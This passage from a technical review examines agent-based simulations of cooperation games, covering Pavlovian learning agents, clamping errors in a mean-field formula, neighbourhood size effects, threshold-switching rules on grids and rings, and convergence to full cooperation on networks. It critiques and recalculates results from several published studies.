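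They also counted the agents whose p was exactly 0 or 1 at the end of a run and accepted the formula only where there were none, a criterion that needs no tolerance. By this standard, the formula works best in chicken with S slightly below zero. The acceptable region extends into the prisoner's dilemma and parts of stag hunt and coordination. The criterion is strict, since a single clamped agent among 2,500 rules out a game although it barely affects x. It also depends on population size, because a larger population is more likely to contain such an agent.

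### How clamping raises cooperation

S and T enter the formula only through βT − αS. With R = 1, P = −1 and equal learning factors, the stable level depends on nothing but the gap between T and S:

x = ½[1 − √((T − S − 2)/(T − S + 2))]

Games with the same gap thus have the same predicted level, but one act of cooperation can have very different consequences in them. These three games all have a gap of 10, and the learning factors are 0.05:

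| T | S | Predicted x | Change in p after cooperating | Change in p after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | 0.092 | −0.041 | +0.004 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.092 | −0.222 | +0.022 |
| 1 | −9 | 0.092 | −0.404 | +0.041 |

The outer two games are on the edge of the prisoner's dilemma, because S equals P in one and T equals R in the other. Merlone and colleagues simulated the game in the bottom row on a 20 by 20 grid. When an agent with a typical p of 0.092 happens to cooperate, its p would drop to −0.31, but clamping stops it at 0. In the formula, p has to climb back from −0.31. In the simulation, it starts from 0 and the agent soon cooperates again, so there is more cooperation than predicted.

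We can estimate the size of this error by following one agent. After falling to 0, its p rises by nearly 0.04 with each defection until it cooperates, which takes about seven rounds on average. Its p then falls back to 0 or close to it. Cooperating about once in seven rounds corresponds to a cooperation level near 0.14, which is 50% higher than the formula gives. In the top row, an agent with p = 0.092 can cooperate twice in a row before the model has to clamp p.

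Smaller learning factors reduce the error. With a factor of 0.01 instead of 0.05, one act of cooperation in the bottom row lowers p by only 0.08, and Merlone and colleagues found that the region without clamped agents grew. Equal learning factors cancel out of the formula, but their size still affects the level that a clamped population reaches. Smaller factors also slow learning. Near the stable level, according to the formula, the remaining gap shrinks by about half per round with a factor of 0.05 and by about a tenth with 0.01.

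Large steps can also make predictions based on the starting ratio unreliable. The classification that Merlone and colleagues published in 2012 includes a stag hunt, a game in which R is the highest payoff, with T = 0, R = 6, P = −21, S = −25 and learning factors of 0.05. The stable level is 0.54 and the threshold is 0.75. A population that starts at 0.2 jumps to 0.68 and then settles at the stable level. One that starts at 0.1 jumps to 0.84, beyond the threshold, and ends in full cooperation. The second population starts with fewer cooperators but ends with more because so many defectors receive a heavy punishment at once. The same can happen in a prisoner's dilemma if the punishments are large enough.

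With more moderate steps, the starting ratio matters much less. Merlone and colleagues tried starting probabilities from 0 to 1 in five games with T = 5 and different values of S, and nearly all runs reached the same level. Only very high starting probabilities led to a different level, as the formula implies. For T = 5 and S = −1, the threshold is 0.854.

### Payoffs of the same sign and smaller neighbourhoods

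In these tests P was negative and R positive. When Merlone and colleagues made both positive, fluctuating behaviour disappeared and the formula failed for every T and S. When they made both negative, the formula held for a wider range of T and S, and fluctuating agents also appeared in games that had previously ended in unanimous cooperation.

Merlone and colleagues say this expansion is not fully explained and leave it to future research. Their 2012 classification accounts for part of it. Universal cooperation can't persist when R is negative, and if P is also negative, there is exactly one steady level of cooperation between 0 and 1.

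The test was also repeated with Moore neighbourhoods of depth 1, 5, 10 and 50, the last of which covers the whole grid. The region in which the formula applies shrank slightly as neighbourhoods became smaller. At depth 1, the share of cooperators among an agent and its eight neighbours can take only ten values, from 0/9 to 9/9, so payoffs change in coarse steps. An agent's p then swings more widely and reaches 0 more often.

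The absence of clamped agents shows only that one assumption in the formula's derivation holds. The derivation also assumes that every agent faces the same x, which is no longer true in a small neighbourhood because local ratios differ. Agents whose neighbours cooperate may also be more or less likely than average to cooperate themselves. A population with no clamped agents can therefore still settle at a different level from the predicted one.

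### Beyond straight payoff lines

The balance condition applies to payoff functions of any shape. If both functions are parabolas, the condition is a cubic equation, and for other shapes a computer can search for the values of x that make its two sides equal. The group algorithm is equally general, since it only needs the values of C(x) and D(x) in each round.

In the contribution games of 2015, Szilagyi compared the balance condition with simulations for five pairs of payoff functions, two of them curved. In two of the straight-line games the difference between D and C varies with x:

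| C(x) | D(x) | Cost of contributing | Stable solution | Unstable solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | 2.5x − 1 | grows with x | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2x − 1 | 1.5x − 0.5 | shrinks with x | 0.227 | 0.631 |

Simulations with 10,000 agents matched both. The game in which the cost grows with the number of contributors had the highest stable level of the five. When nobody else contributes (x = 0), contributing costs nothing, so defectors lose as much as cooperators and change quickly.

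The one clear failure among the five was the curved game described earlier, in which a population froze well above the stable solution. Szilagyi tested only the balance condition on that game. The group algorithm would suit such a case better because it tracks the agents that have locked into one action.

In *Agent-based simulation of an n-person game with parabolic payoff functions*, Szilagyi and Somogyi (2010) used two parabolas as payoff functions, crossing at x = 0.3 and x = 0.7. One action is better between these points and the other outside them, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The idea comes from John Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell survives only if it has neither too few nor too many living neighbours. Szilagyi and Somogyi simulated all six possible positions of the two curves for Pavlovian agents, for "greedy" agents, who copy their most successful neighbour, and for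 "conformist" agents, who copy the majority. The results followed predictable tendencies only when the agents were greedy or conformist and responded to the whole population. Pavlovian agents produced unexpected results even when they responded to the whole population.

The balance condition can still hold for parabolas. It held for every starting ratio in one of the two curved contribution games, and for starting ratios up to 0.5 in the other. But a cubic equation can have three solutions between 0 and 1 instead of two, and wherever both payoffs are positive, agents can freeze before they reach any of them. The shape of the payoff curves then matters less than their height above zero, which the six positions don't specify.

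Szilagyi's *A General N-Person Game Solver for Pavlovian Agents* describes a program for exploring such games. The program accepts arbitrary payoff functions, including ones with adjustable parameters, and makes it easy to vary several of a model's parameters at once. Researchers can use it to compute a wider range of games, but each result holds only for the values entered. The formula, by contrast, shows that S and T matter only through βT − αS.

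A survey of 81 games illustrates the risk of relying on simulation alone. In *Emergent Behavior of “Rational” Agents in Some Forgotten N-Person Games*, Szilagyi (2015) allowed only the values −1, 0 and 1 for T, R, P and S, which gives nine straight-line payoff functions for cooperators and nine for defectors, and simulated every combination. The 10,000 agents had Moore neighbourhoods, and half of them cooperated at the start. They were greedy, so the survey doesn't test any prediction about Pavlovian agents.

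Everyone ended up defecting in the 27 games where D was above C and cooperating in the 27 where C was above D. Szilagyi calls both results obvious, but the pattern doesn't always hold. In the contribution games, greedy agents with the same kind of neighbourhood ended with more than 80% cooperation even though D was 0.5 above C everywhere.

The results were stranger in the nine games where both actions had the same payoff function. The cooperation ratio stayed at one half when every agent always received 0 or always received 1, but the whole population ended up defecting when every agent always received −1. Szilagyi suggests that the punishment for any action may be the cause. But greedy agents only compare payoffs, and under the paper's rule they keep their action when the best payoffs are tied. Payoffs are tied whether everyone receives −1 or everyone receives 0, so the difference must come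 from a detail of the program that the paper doesn't describe.

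## What changes when learning agents respond only to nearby neighbours?

When reinforcement agents respond to the whole population, every cooperator receives the same payoff, and so does every defector. When they respond only to nearby neighbours, one cooperator can receive a reward while another receives a punishment in the same round. What happens next then depends on where the cooperators are as well as on the overall cooperation ratio x.

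### Why the formula for x no longer works

Merlone and colleagues begin their derivation with the change to expect in one agent's probability of cooperating, and that step still holds. With the payoffs C = 2x − 1 and D = 2x − 0.5 and equal learning factors, the expected change in pᵢ is α times

pᵢ(2xᵢ − 1) − (1 − pᵢ)(2xᵢ − 0.5)

where xᵢ is now the share of cooperators among agent i's own neighbours. The problem arises when we average over all agents, because the expression multiplies pᵢ by xᵢ. If everyone faces the same x, the average of that product is simply x². With local neighbours it is x² + K, where K is the covariance between an agent's p and the cooperation around it. K is positive if agents with a high p tend to have cooperating neighbours and negative if they tend to have defecting ones. Leaving aside clamping and the edges of the grid, the change in x becomes α times

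4x² − 3.5x + 0.5 + 4K

When K = 0, this is the equation for the whole population, with a stable level of 0.180 and a threshold of 0.695. If K were 0.03, the stable level would be 0.247 and the threshold 0.628. If K stayed above 0.066, there would be no steady level, and cooperation would rise from any starting point.

But K can't be calculated from x. It changes from round to round, and the change depends on how an agent's p is related to the actions of its neighbours' neighbours. An equation for that relationship would involve agents still further away, and so on. The group algorithm fails too, because it gives agents with the same p and the same last action the same payoff, wherever they are.

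K can be positive or negative. One more cooperator among an agent's eight neighbours raises its payoff by 0.25 whichever action it takes, and a higher payoff strengthens that action. On average, the extra cooperator therefore makes agents who mostly cooperate more cooperative and agents who mostly defect less cooperative. With a learning factor of 0.1, the average effect is to raise p by 0.02 if p is 0.9, but to lower p by 0.016 if p is 0.18.

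### From a jump to a gradual change

Szilagyi ran the same game with both kinds of neighbourhood, using 10,000 agents and starting ratios of 0, 0.65, 0.69, 0.71, 0.73, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. When every agent responded to the whole population, the result changed abruptly between starting ratios of 0.69 and 0.71, which lie on either side of the threshold. When each agent had at most eight neighbours, the result changed more gradually with the starting ratio.

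Chance differences between neighbourhoods account for part of this. Suppose every agent's p equals the starting ratio. If agents respond to the whole population, p is expected to fall for everyone in the first round at a ratio of 0.69 and to rise for everyone at 0.71. If they respond to only eight neighbours, some agents have more cooperators around them than others by chance. p is then expected to rise for 53% of agents away from the edges at a ratio of 0.69, and for 58% at 0.71.

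Small groups can also sustain cooperation on their own. A cooperator avoids a negative payoff if at least four of its eight neighbours cooperate. A group of cooperators can therefore last forever, whatever happens on the rest of the grid, if each member has at least four neighbours within the group. Twelve agents are enough, arranged as a four-by-four block without its corners. When agents respond to the whole population instead, every cooperator risks a negative payoff unless half of all agents cooperate. A higher starting ratio probably lets more of these groups form, which would make the final level of cooperation rise gradually.

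Szilagyi shows one curve for each starting ratio and doesn't say how many runs it is based on. In *Finite Neighborhood Binary Games*, Zhao, Szidarovszky and Szilagyi (2007) simulated 10,000 reinforcement agents 16 times, always starting from p = 0.5. The runs were so similar that the average cooperation ratio was accurate to at least two decimal places. A single run of this size is therefore probably a good guide to the overall level of cooperation, except near a threshold.

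In the same study, Zhao and colleagues varied the payoff S step by step, which turned the prisoner's dilemma into chicken and then into two further games. They found that cooperation always settled at a steady level, which changed smoothly with S.

### A grid divided in half

Szilagyi's experiment with defectors in the upper half of the grid and cooperators in the lower half also included smaller neighbourhoods. With the whole population as the neighbourhood, change began among the cooperators. The smaller neighbourhoods led to different results:

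- At depth one, cooperators gradually appeared in the upper half. Szilagyi shows the grid after 500 rounds.
- At depth ten, also after 500 rounds, there was a "protective layer" in which nobody cooperated.

At depth one, the upper half gradually fills with cooperators. Szilagyi describes it as "infected", but the payoffs suggest that cooperation did not spread from the lower half. The two halves must have started with p near 0 and near 1, since otherwise the border would have vanished after one round. A defector surrounded by defectors receives −0.5, so with a learning factor of 0.1 its p rises by 0.05 every round until it cooperates. At depth one, this happens even to agents just two rows above the border, who would start cooperating without the lower half because they have no neighbours there.

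The defectors directly on the border do have cooperating neighbours, and this is exactly why they keep defecting. Three of their eight neighbours cooperate, which gives them a payoff of 0.25. Szilagyi doesn't explain the protective layer, but it is probably a thicker version of this row. Defection has a positive payoff wherever more than a quarter of an agent's neighbours cooperate, and a deeper neighbourhood lets more rows of defectors benefit from the cooperators below. These are the payoffs at the start:

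| Neighbourhood | Number of neighbours | Share cooperating around a cooperator on the border | Its payoff | Rows of defectors with a positive payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 8 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Depth 10 | 440 | 0.523 | 0.045 | 5 |
| Whole population | 9,999 | 0.500 | about 0 | all |

The layer thus starts about half as thick as the neighbourhood is deep. It can then widen, because once agents further up begin to cooperate, they raise the payoffs of the defectors just behind the layer, and some of those defectors also lock into defection.

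The table also shows why the lower half survives at depths one and ten. A cooperator on the border has cooperators beside and below it and defectors only above it, so the defectors around it never outnumber the cooperators. This advantage shrinks as the neighbourhood grows and disappears when the neighbourhood covers the whole grid. Half of the agents cooperate at the start in every case, but cooperation then grows when neighbourhoods are small and collapses when every agent responds to all the others.

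Each of these pictures comes from one run. The details would vary between runs, but the position of the layer should not, because it follows from the payoffs.

### Degrees of cooperation

The agents so far either cooperate or defect. Zhao, Szidarovszky and Szilagyi (2008), in *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of Sexes Games*, extend the model to a continuous state, in which agents can cooperate to varying degrees. They include Pavlovian agents, several other personalities and the influence of the media. They could study the model's long-run behaviour only by simulation because its equations are so complicated.

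Power reports that these three researchers found neighbourhood depth to be the central factor in how cooperation develops in their continuous model, with cooperation dominant when neighbourhoods are small. This agrees with the results from the divided grid. But Power gives no figures and doesn't say which personalities produced the result, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement agents in particular.

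### Agents who move

On a grid, agents keep the same neighbours throughout. To study what happens when neighbours change, Power modelled the town of Catalina in Newfoundland with 271 agents. The buildings come from satellite imagery, and each agent's age, gender, education and type of work come from census tables. The payoff lines, which Power takes from Szilagyi's *Simulation of multi-agent Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2003), are again C = 2x − 1 and D = 2x − 0.5, with some random noise.

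Each round represents 12 hours, and a run covers a year. Agents travel between home and work or school. They go to the expected place with probability 0.9 and otherwise stay at home or visit another business or service. Some workers leave town for weeks at a time.

Under Power's learning rule, unlike Szilagyi's, an agent's next action depends on the average payoff in its neighbourhood as well as on its own probability of cooperating. These agents therefore need information about other agents' payoffs.

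Power compared two neighbourhood radii, each with mobile agents and with agents who never left home. Half of the agents cooperated at the start. The paper describes the results in words and graphs:

| Radius | Mobile agents | Fixed agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | Steady majority of cooperators | Slightly larger majority, growing a little after round 300 |
| 150 metres | About as many cooperators as defectors | More defectors than cooperators in nearly every round |

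Fixed agents with a radius of 50 metres ended up behaving differently in different parts of town. In the thinly populated west and south, agents settled permanently into cooperation. Small clusters of defectors formed in the north-east and the centre, while agents in the more densely populated areas kept switching between cooperation and defection. The same radius includes more neighbours where houses are close together, so this single run allows a comparison of neighbourhood sizes.

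The simplest case, two agents with no other neighbours, shows why isolated agents tend to cooperate. If both defect, each receives −0.5. If only one defects, the cooperator receives −1. Only mutual cooperation gives both a positive payoff, so it is the only outcome in which neither has a reason to change. In a large group, defectors can permanently exploit the cooperators around them.

Power attributes the difference between fixed and mobile agents to "context preservation", meaning that agents keep meeting the same neighbours. Fixed agents formed larger clusters of cooperators and of defectors. Mobile agents at 150 metres formed small, unstable clusters around the homes of people who had no job to travel to.

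The learning factor in the 2009 model explains the effect of stable neighbours more directly than Power's account, in which they bring familiarity and trust. The model has no variable for trust. Its learning factor rises by 0.10 or 0.15 when an agent repeats its action and falls by 0.10 when it switches. Among the same neighbours, an action that earned a reward will probably earn one again, so the agent repeats it and learns faster each time. An agent who moves may receive a reward for cooperating at home and a punishment for cooperating at work, so it switches more often and its learning factor stays low. In a later thesis, Power (2014) did make agents' choices depend on the degree of trust within a neighbourhood.

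Keeping the same neighbours strengthens whichever action is already rewarded, which may not be cooperation. This may explain why fixed agents cooperated slightly more than mobile ones at 50 metres but less at 150 metres. When half of an agent's many neighbours cooperate, the payoff is about 0 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so keeping the same neighbours mostly reinforces defection. Moving also changes an agent's neighbours less than one might expect, because most agents alternate between the same two places and meet many of the same agents.

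The paper shows only one run for each of the four conditions. With 271 agents, chance typically shifts the cooperation ratio by about 0.03 in a single round, and by more if neighbours tend to act alike, so the small advantage of fixed agents at 50 metres could easily be due to chance.

The four runs are weak evidence for Power's conclusions that mobility was the central factor and that the initial percentage of cooperators had little effect. All four started with 50% cooperators, so they can't show the effect of a different starting percentage. The radius also made a larger difference than movement. At 50 metres cooperators were in the majority whether or not agents moved, and at 150 metres they had lost that majority in both cases.

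## What happens on a grid when agents switch whenever their payoff is negative?

Under the threshold rule, an agent switches when its total payoff from its neighbours is negative. Its next action depends only on its current action and on how many neighbours cooperate, so we can list every case.

### Counting neighbours

Fort and Viola put 10,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid and update them all simultaneously. With R = 1, P = −1, T = τ > 1 and S = −τ as before, the total for an agent with four neighbours is:

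| Cooperating neighbours | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperated | 4 | 3 − τ | 2 − 2τ | 1 − 3τ | −4τ |
| Agent defected | 4τ | 3τ − 1 | 2τ − 2 | τ − 3 | −4 |

Because τ is above 1, eight of these ten totals have a fixed sign. The exceptions are 3 − τ and τ − 3, which both change sign at τ = 3. Raising the temptation from 1.1 to 2.9 therefore changes the agents' payoffs but not their behaviour.

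With eight neighbours, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours receives n − (8 − n)τ, which is zero when τ = n/(8 − n). This gives thresholds of 5/3, 3 and 7 for n = 5, 6 and 7. Smaller values of n give thresholds of 1 or less, which are outside the prisoner's dilemma. Defectors' payoffs change sign at the same three values of τ.

The thresholds coincide because the payoffs are symmetric (P = −R and S = −T), so one rule covers both cooperators and defectors. A neighbour matches an agent if it took the same action. Unless its total payoff is exactly zero, an agent cooperates in the next round if it has more than τ times as many matching neighbours as non-matching ones, and otherwise it defects. For example, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators has a positive payoff and keeps cooperating, and a defector surrounded by defectors has a negative payoff and switches to cooperating.

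Agents who imitate their best-scoring neighbour also change behaviour only at certain values of the temptation payoff, a result that *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) attributes to Nowak and May. But those thresholds come from comparing two agents with different neighbourhoods, as in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026).

### Cooperation falls in steps

Fort and Viola averaged the final cooperation ratio over 100 random starts. It was constant between thresholds and dropped at each one:

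| Neighbours | Range of τ | Matching neighbours needed to cooperate next | Cooperation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 0.485 |
| 4 | above 3 | 4 | 0.280 |
| 8 | 1 to 5/3 | 5 | 0.563 |
| 8 | 5/3 to 3 | 6 | 0.436 |
| 8 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 0.366 |
| 8 | above 7 | 8 | 0.320 |

A single defector in a field of cooperators shows why the drop at τ = 3 is so large with four neighbours. Below 3, each cooperator next to the defector still has a positive total payoff, 3 − τ, so neither it nor the defector ever switches. Above 3, all four of these cooperators switch to defection. In the next round, the original defector has only defectors around it and starts cooperating, while the cooperators next to the four new defectors switch to defection. The disturbance moves outwards by one cell per round.

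In a further check with twelve neighbours, Fort and Viola found a cooperation ratio of about 0.8, but only for τ below 7/5. They conclude that a larger neighbourhood can increase cooperation if the temptation is kept smaller. Both effects follow from the number of matching neighbours an agent needs. At the lowest temptations a bare majority is enough, and a bare majority is a smaller share of a larger neighbourhood: 3 of 4 is 75%, 5 of 8 is 62.5% and 7 of 12 is about 58%. But a slim majority can only make up for a small temptation. With z neighbours, where z is even, the bare majority stops being enough at

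τ = (z + 2)/(z − 2)

which is 3 for four neighbours, 5/3 for eight and 7/5 for twelve, and gets ever closer to 1 as z grows.

At a fixed temptation τ, adding neighbours can therefore raise or lower cooperation. Going from four neighbours to eight raises it from 0.485 to 0.563 when τ is 1.5, but lowers it from 0.485 to 0.436 when τ is 2. When τ is 4, the same change raises cooperation from 0.280 to 0.366, because an agent with eight neighbours needs only seven of them to match, while an agent with four needs all four.

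### What a calculation without positions predicts

Fort and Viola compare their simulations with a mean-field approximation, a calculation that ignores who is next to whom and treats every neighbourhood as a random sample of the population. At a steady level, as many agents must switch from cooperation to defection as the other way. If a share c of the population cooperates and τ is below 3, a cooperator with four neighbours switches when two or more of them defect, and a defector switches when three or more do. Counting every arrangement of the neighbours, the balance is

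6c³(1 − c)² + 4c²(1 − c)³ + c(1 − c)⁴ = 4c(1 − c)⁴ + (1 − c)⁵

The factor 6 is there because two defectors can occupy four positions in six ways, and the factors of 4 because a single neighbour that differs from the other three can be in any of four positions. The appendix to the paper leaves these factors out and so treats each number of defecting neighbours as if it could arise in only one way. This exaggerates how often all the neighbours act alike. The omission changes all six predictions:

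| Neighbours | Range of τ | Simulation | Published mean-field value | With all arrangements counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 0.485 | 0.430 | 0.378 |
| 4 | above 3 | 0.280 | 0.342 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 1 to 5/3 | 0.563 | 0.461 | 0.412 |
| 8 | 5/3 to 3 | 0.436 | 0.420 | 0.328 |
| 8 | 3 to 7 | 0.366 | 0.386 | 0.258 |
| 8 | above 7 | 0.320 | 0.334 | 0.176 |

With the factors restored, the approximation is worse for eight neighbours than for four. The error is at least 0.108 for eight, compared with 0.107 and 0.035 for four. Fort and Viola write that the approximation improves with more neighbours, as one would expect, and this appears to be true of the published values, most of which are close to the simulations for eight neighbours.

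The corrected values are also too low in every case, whereas the published ones are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The agents' positions on the grid therefore increase cooperation in every case. Neighbours probably match more often than they would by chance, and matching leads to cooperation.

At the lowest temptations, a mean-field calculation can't reproduce a cooperating majority. Suppose half of the agents cooperate and each neighbourhood is a random sample. Most of an agent's neighbours are then as likely to match it as to differ from it, but the agent defects if exactly half match, so fewer than half of the agents cooperate in the next round. Starting with more than half cooperating doesn't help, because more cooperators than defectors then switch. The ratios of 0.563 and 0.8 must therefore come from how the agents are arranged.

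Position matters less if agents respond to one neighbour at a time and partly at random. Fort and Pérez (2005), in *The Fate of Spatial Dilemmas with Different Fuzzy Measures of Success*, had each agent in turn play one randomly chosen neighbour, with τ = 2. Both players then kept their actions with probability 1 after T, 2/3 after R, 1/3 after P and 0 after S. A cooperator therefore switches a third of the time after meeting another cooperator and always after meeting a defector, while a defector switches two thirds of the time after meeting another defector. The balance is

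c²/3 + c(1 − c) = 2(1 − c)²/3

and its solution is 0.36. The simulated grid settled at about the same level, with either four or eight neighbours, and showed no clear spatial pattern. Even a pair of cooperators often breaks up under this rule, so lasting patches of cooperation have little chance to form.

### Clusters of cooperators and defectors

A cluster is a connected group of agents who take the same action. Fort and Viola found that on a 400 by 400 grid, with four neighbours per agent and τ below 3, the number of defecting clusters of a given size falls as a power law with an exponent of about −1.79. Defecting clusters ten times as large are thus about 60 times as rare, whatever the starting size. Cooperating clusters also vary widely in size but fit a power law much less well.

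Fort and Viola trace this difference to the number of cooperating neighbours each kind of agent needs. A cooperator needs three to keep cooperating, while a defector needs only two to keep defecting. A straight line of defectors one cell wide across a field of cooperators can therefore last permanently, because each defector has two cooperating neighbours and a total payoff of 2τ − 2. The same line of cooperators in a field of defectors would break up at once, since each would receive 2 − 2τ. A strip of cooperators must be at least two cells wide to last.

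Thin lines can also connect distant parts of the grid. If agents defected at random, more than about 59% of them would normally have to defect for a defecting cluster to stretch from one side of a large grid to the other. Here only 51.5% defect, yet such clusters are common. Defecting clusters are only slightly thinner than cooperating ones, however. On average, 86% of the agents in a defecting cluster have a neighbour outside it, compared with 82% in a cooperating cluster, so neither kind has much of an interior.

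Above τ = 3 the power law disappears. Most defecting clusters are either single agents or span the grid, and cooperators form small, ladder-shaped clusters with no interior. With eight neighbours, both kinds of cluster follow a power law with an exponent of −1.62 when τ is below 5/3. Between 5/3 and 3, only the defecting clusters clearly follow one, with an exponent of −1.98. The power law becomes fainter between 3 and 7 and disappears above 7.

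Fort and Viola suggest that this may be self-organised criticality, in which a system reaches a state with fluctuations of every size without being tuned. They also found that fluctuations in the cooperation ratio over time follow a power law, as do cluster sizes for several other payoff matrices. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the cluster sizes follow the power law over only about a hundredfold range, and the fluctuations over time come from the period before the population settles, which they lengthened by using a million agents and starting with only 10% cooperators.

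On small grids the agents often reach an arrangement in which every total is positive, so nobody switches again. Fort and Viola show one on a 6 by 6 grid and call such arrangements Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent could receive more without another receiving less, but this isn't true in general. For example, if τ = 2 and one full column defects on a grid with joined edges while everyone else cooperates, each defector receives 2, each cooperator beside the column receives 1, and all other agents receive 4. Nobody switches because every total is positive, yet every agent would receive 4 if everyone cooperated. On large grids the agents do not reach an arrangement in which every total is positive, and many keep switching.

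### Updating one agent at a time

Fort and Viola also ran the model updating agents one at a time. The thresholds stayed the same, but the power laws disappeared and cooperation fell in all six ranges. With four neighbours, cooperation was about 0.34 below τ = 3 and 0.23 above. With eight neighbours, it was 0.34, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.13, from the lowest range of temptation to the highest.

These levels are lower than even the corrected mean-field values, while those under simultaneous updating are higher. As with the pair of defectors described earlier, the difference arises because simultaneous updating lets neighbouring defectors switch together. In an area of defectors with four neighbours each, the whole interior then starts cooperating at once. If agents update in turn, the first to switch is alone. When τ is above 3, this one cooperator gives each of its neighbours a positive total payoff,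 so they keep defecting, while the cooperator loses 4τ and switches back at its next turn. When τ is below 3, a defector needs two cooperating neighbours for a positive total, so more of the area can change.

Much of the cooperation in the main results therefore depends on large groups of dissatisfied defectors switching in the same round. This is a serious limitation if the agents are meant to represent people or firms.

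### Agents on a ring

On a ring, the number of neighbours can vary more freely than on a grid. Pereira and Martinez (2010), in *Pavlovian Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 1,000 agents with 2 to 30 neighbours each and averaged 1,000 runs for every setting. They raised the temptation, T, from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.01. Their payoffs are the same as Fort and Viola's, so T is equal to τ. When an agent has an odd number of neighbours in their model, it also plays against itself.

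The paper gives an exact general formula for the thresholds. A defector with c cooperators among its z neighbours is on the borderline between staying and switching when the temptation T = (z − c)/c, and a cooperator is when T = c/(z − c). With eight neighbours, the only threshold between 1 and 2 is 5/3. With 24 neighbours, there are four thresholds above 1 and up to 2: 13/11, 7/5, 5/3 and 2. (The list printed in the paper includes values that belong to 26 neighbours.) In a series of runs from the same starting arrangement, the pattern of cooperators and defectors changed only at these four values of T and just above T = 1.

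Pereira and Martinez also use the formula to set limits on cluster size. A cooperator stays if more than zT/(T + R) of its neighbours cooperate, and a defector stays if fewer than that number defect. They conclude that a stable cluster of cooperators needs at least this many members, and that a stable cluster of defectors can have at most this many. But the formula gives a number of neighbours, which can differ from the number of agents in a cluster. With 22 neighbours and T = 1.3, the formula gives a limit of 12 defectors. If 12 defectors sit side by side among cooperators, the cooperator just beyond either end of the group has 11 defecting neighbours and 11 cooperating ones. Its total payoff is −3.3, so it switches and the group grows. The largest group that stays unchanged has nine defectors.

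A solid block of cooperators surrounded only by defectors can't keep its full width on a ring, however large the block is. Half of the neighbours of each agent at its ends are outside the block, and when T is above R, a cooperator needs more than half of its neighbours to cooperate if it is to keep cooperating. The end agents can do so only if their neighbourhoods also include other cooperators beyond the defectors.

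### Steady shares and changing agents

Pereira and Martinez found two kinds of long-run outcome. In the cooperative phase, a majority cooperates. In what they call the quasi-regular phase, the cooperation ratio stays near one half, although many agents switch every round. This happens when groups of dissatisfied defectors switch at different times, so some groups start cooperating while others stop. With 24 neighbours and 30% cooperators at the start, the population ended in the cooperative phase for every temptation below 2 and in the quasi-regular phase at 2.

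Starting shares of cooperators equally far from one half, such as 30% and 70%, led to the same outcome. This is because reversing every agent's starting action leaves each with the same number of matching neighbours, so the matching rule gives the same next round except where an agent's total is exactly zero. In the extreme case, where everyone starts by defecting, all agents switch together and everyone cooperates from the second round onwards.

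Pereira and Martinez never found a defecting majority, which they attribute to the negative payoffs inside large groups of defectors. This argument rules out permanent, solid defection, but a majority can still defect in any given round. On Fort and Viola's grid, 56% of agents with eight neighbours defect when τ is between 5/3 and 3, and 72% of agents with four neighbours defect when τ is above 3. The ring simulations stopped at a temptation of 2, although these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma at any temptation above 1. With eight neighbours and T = 1.67, the cooperation ratio settled at about one half on the ring but is 0.436 on the grid, even though both have the same thresholds.

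Pereira and Martinez also report that there is no chaotic phase, because the final cooperation ratio hardly varied between runs. But the ratio can be stable even when individual agents' actions are very sensitive to small changes. With two neighbours and any T above 1, an agent cooperates in the next round only if it and both neighbours took the same action in the current one. If one agent in a fully cooperating ring defects, there are three defectors in the next round, and the disturbance then spreads by one agent on each side every round. The agents' positions also matter a lot in this case, because the mean-field balance, c = c³ + (1 − c)³, predicts a steady cooperation ratio of one third, not one half.

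The effect of adding neighbours is clearest at T = 1, the lowest temptation, which Pereira and Martinez (2009) studied separately in *Prisoner's Dilemma*. About half the agents cooperated when each had two or four neighbours. With six or more, a majority cooperated, but this majority shrank as neighbours increased towards 30. The paper concludes that more connections reduce cooperation, but this leaves out the rise from four neighbours to six. That rise agrees with Fort and Viola's results for four, eight and twelve neighbours, and the later decline suggests that their trend would not continue indefinitely.

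T = 1 is a special case, however. T then equals R, so the game isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent with exactly half of its neighbours cooperating receives a total payoff of zero. Pereira and Martinez count zero as a loss, so both cooperators and defectors in this position switch. When T is above 1, the cooperators still switch but the defectors stay. This is why the pattern with 24 neighbours changed between T = 1.00 and T = 1.01.

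## How does the shape of a network affect the time until everyone cooperates?

Threshold agents on a large grid can keep switching forever. Under the pairwise rule, in which two neighbours meet and each switches after receiving P or S, everyone eventually cooperates on any finite connected network. Depending on the network's shape, full cooperation can take a few meetings per agent or longer than any simulation could run.

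### Why everyone cooperates in the end

At each step, chance picks one edge of the network and the two agents at its ends meet. Only three kinds of meeting are possible:

| Before | After | Change in the number of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | 0 |
| CD | DD | +1 |
| DD | CC | −2 |

Full cooperation is the only state that no meeting can change. Any defector has at least one neighbour, and a meeting between the two changes at least one agent's move, whether the neighbour cooperates or defects.

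A short series of meetings can lead from any other state to full cooperation. If two neighbours both defect, one meeting makes both cooperate. If only one defects, two meetings are enough, because the first makes both defect and the second makes both cooperate. Each repetition removes at least one defector and adds none, so n agents need at most 2n meetings. Every block of 2n meetings has some chance of containing such a series, so the chance that it never occurs is zero. *Playing With Population Protocols* (2009) gives a brief version of this argument.

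But the chance can be tiny. If 100 agents are all linked to each other, they form 4,950 pairs, so the chance of one particular series of 200 meetings is 1 in 4,950²⁰⁰, a number with 739 digits. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, therefore treat whether agents settle on a common action separately from how fast they do so. In their model, an agent chooses the action that has earned it the highest total reward so far. An agent that remembers only its last meeting follows the pairwise rule.

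### When everyone is linked to everyone else

Suppose a share d of a large, fully linked population defects. A random meeting involves two defectors with probability d² and one of each kind with probability 2d(1 − d). The average change in the number of defectors is therefore

2d(1 − d) − 2d² = 2d(1 − 2d)

The share of defectors tends to rise when it is below one half and fall when it is above, so it stays near one half. With 100 agents, the number of defectors is typically within about six of 50.

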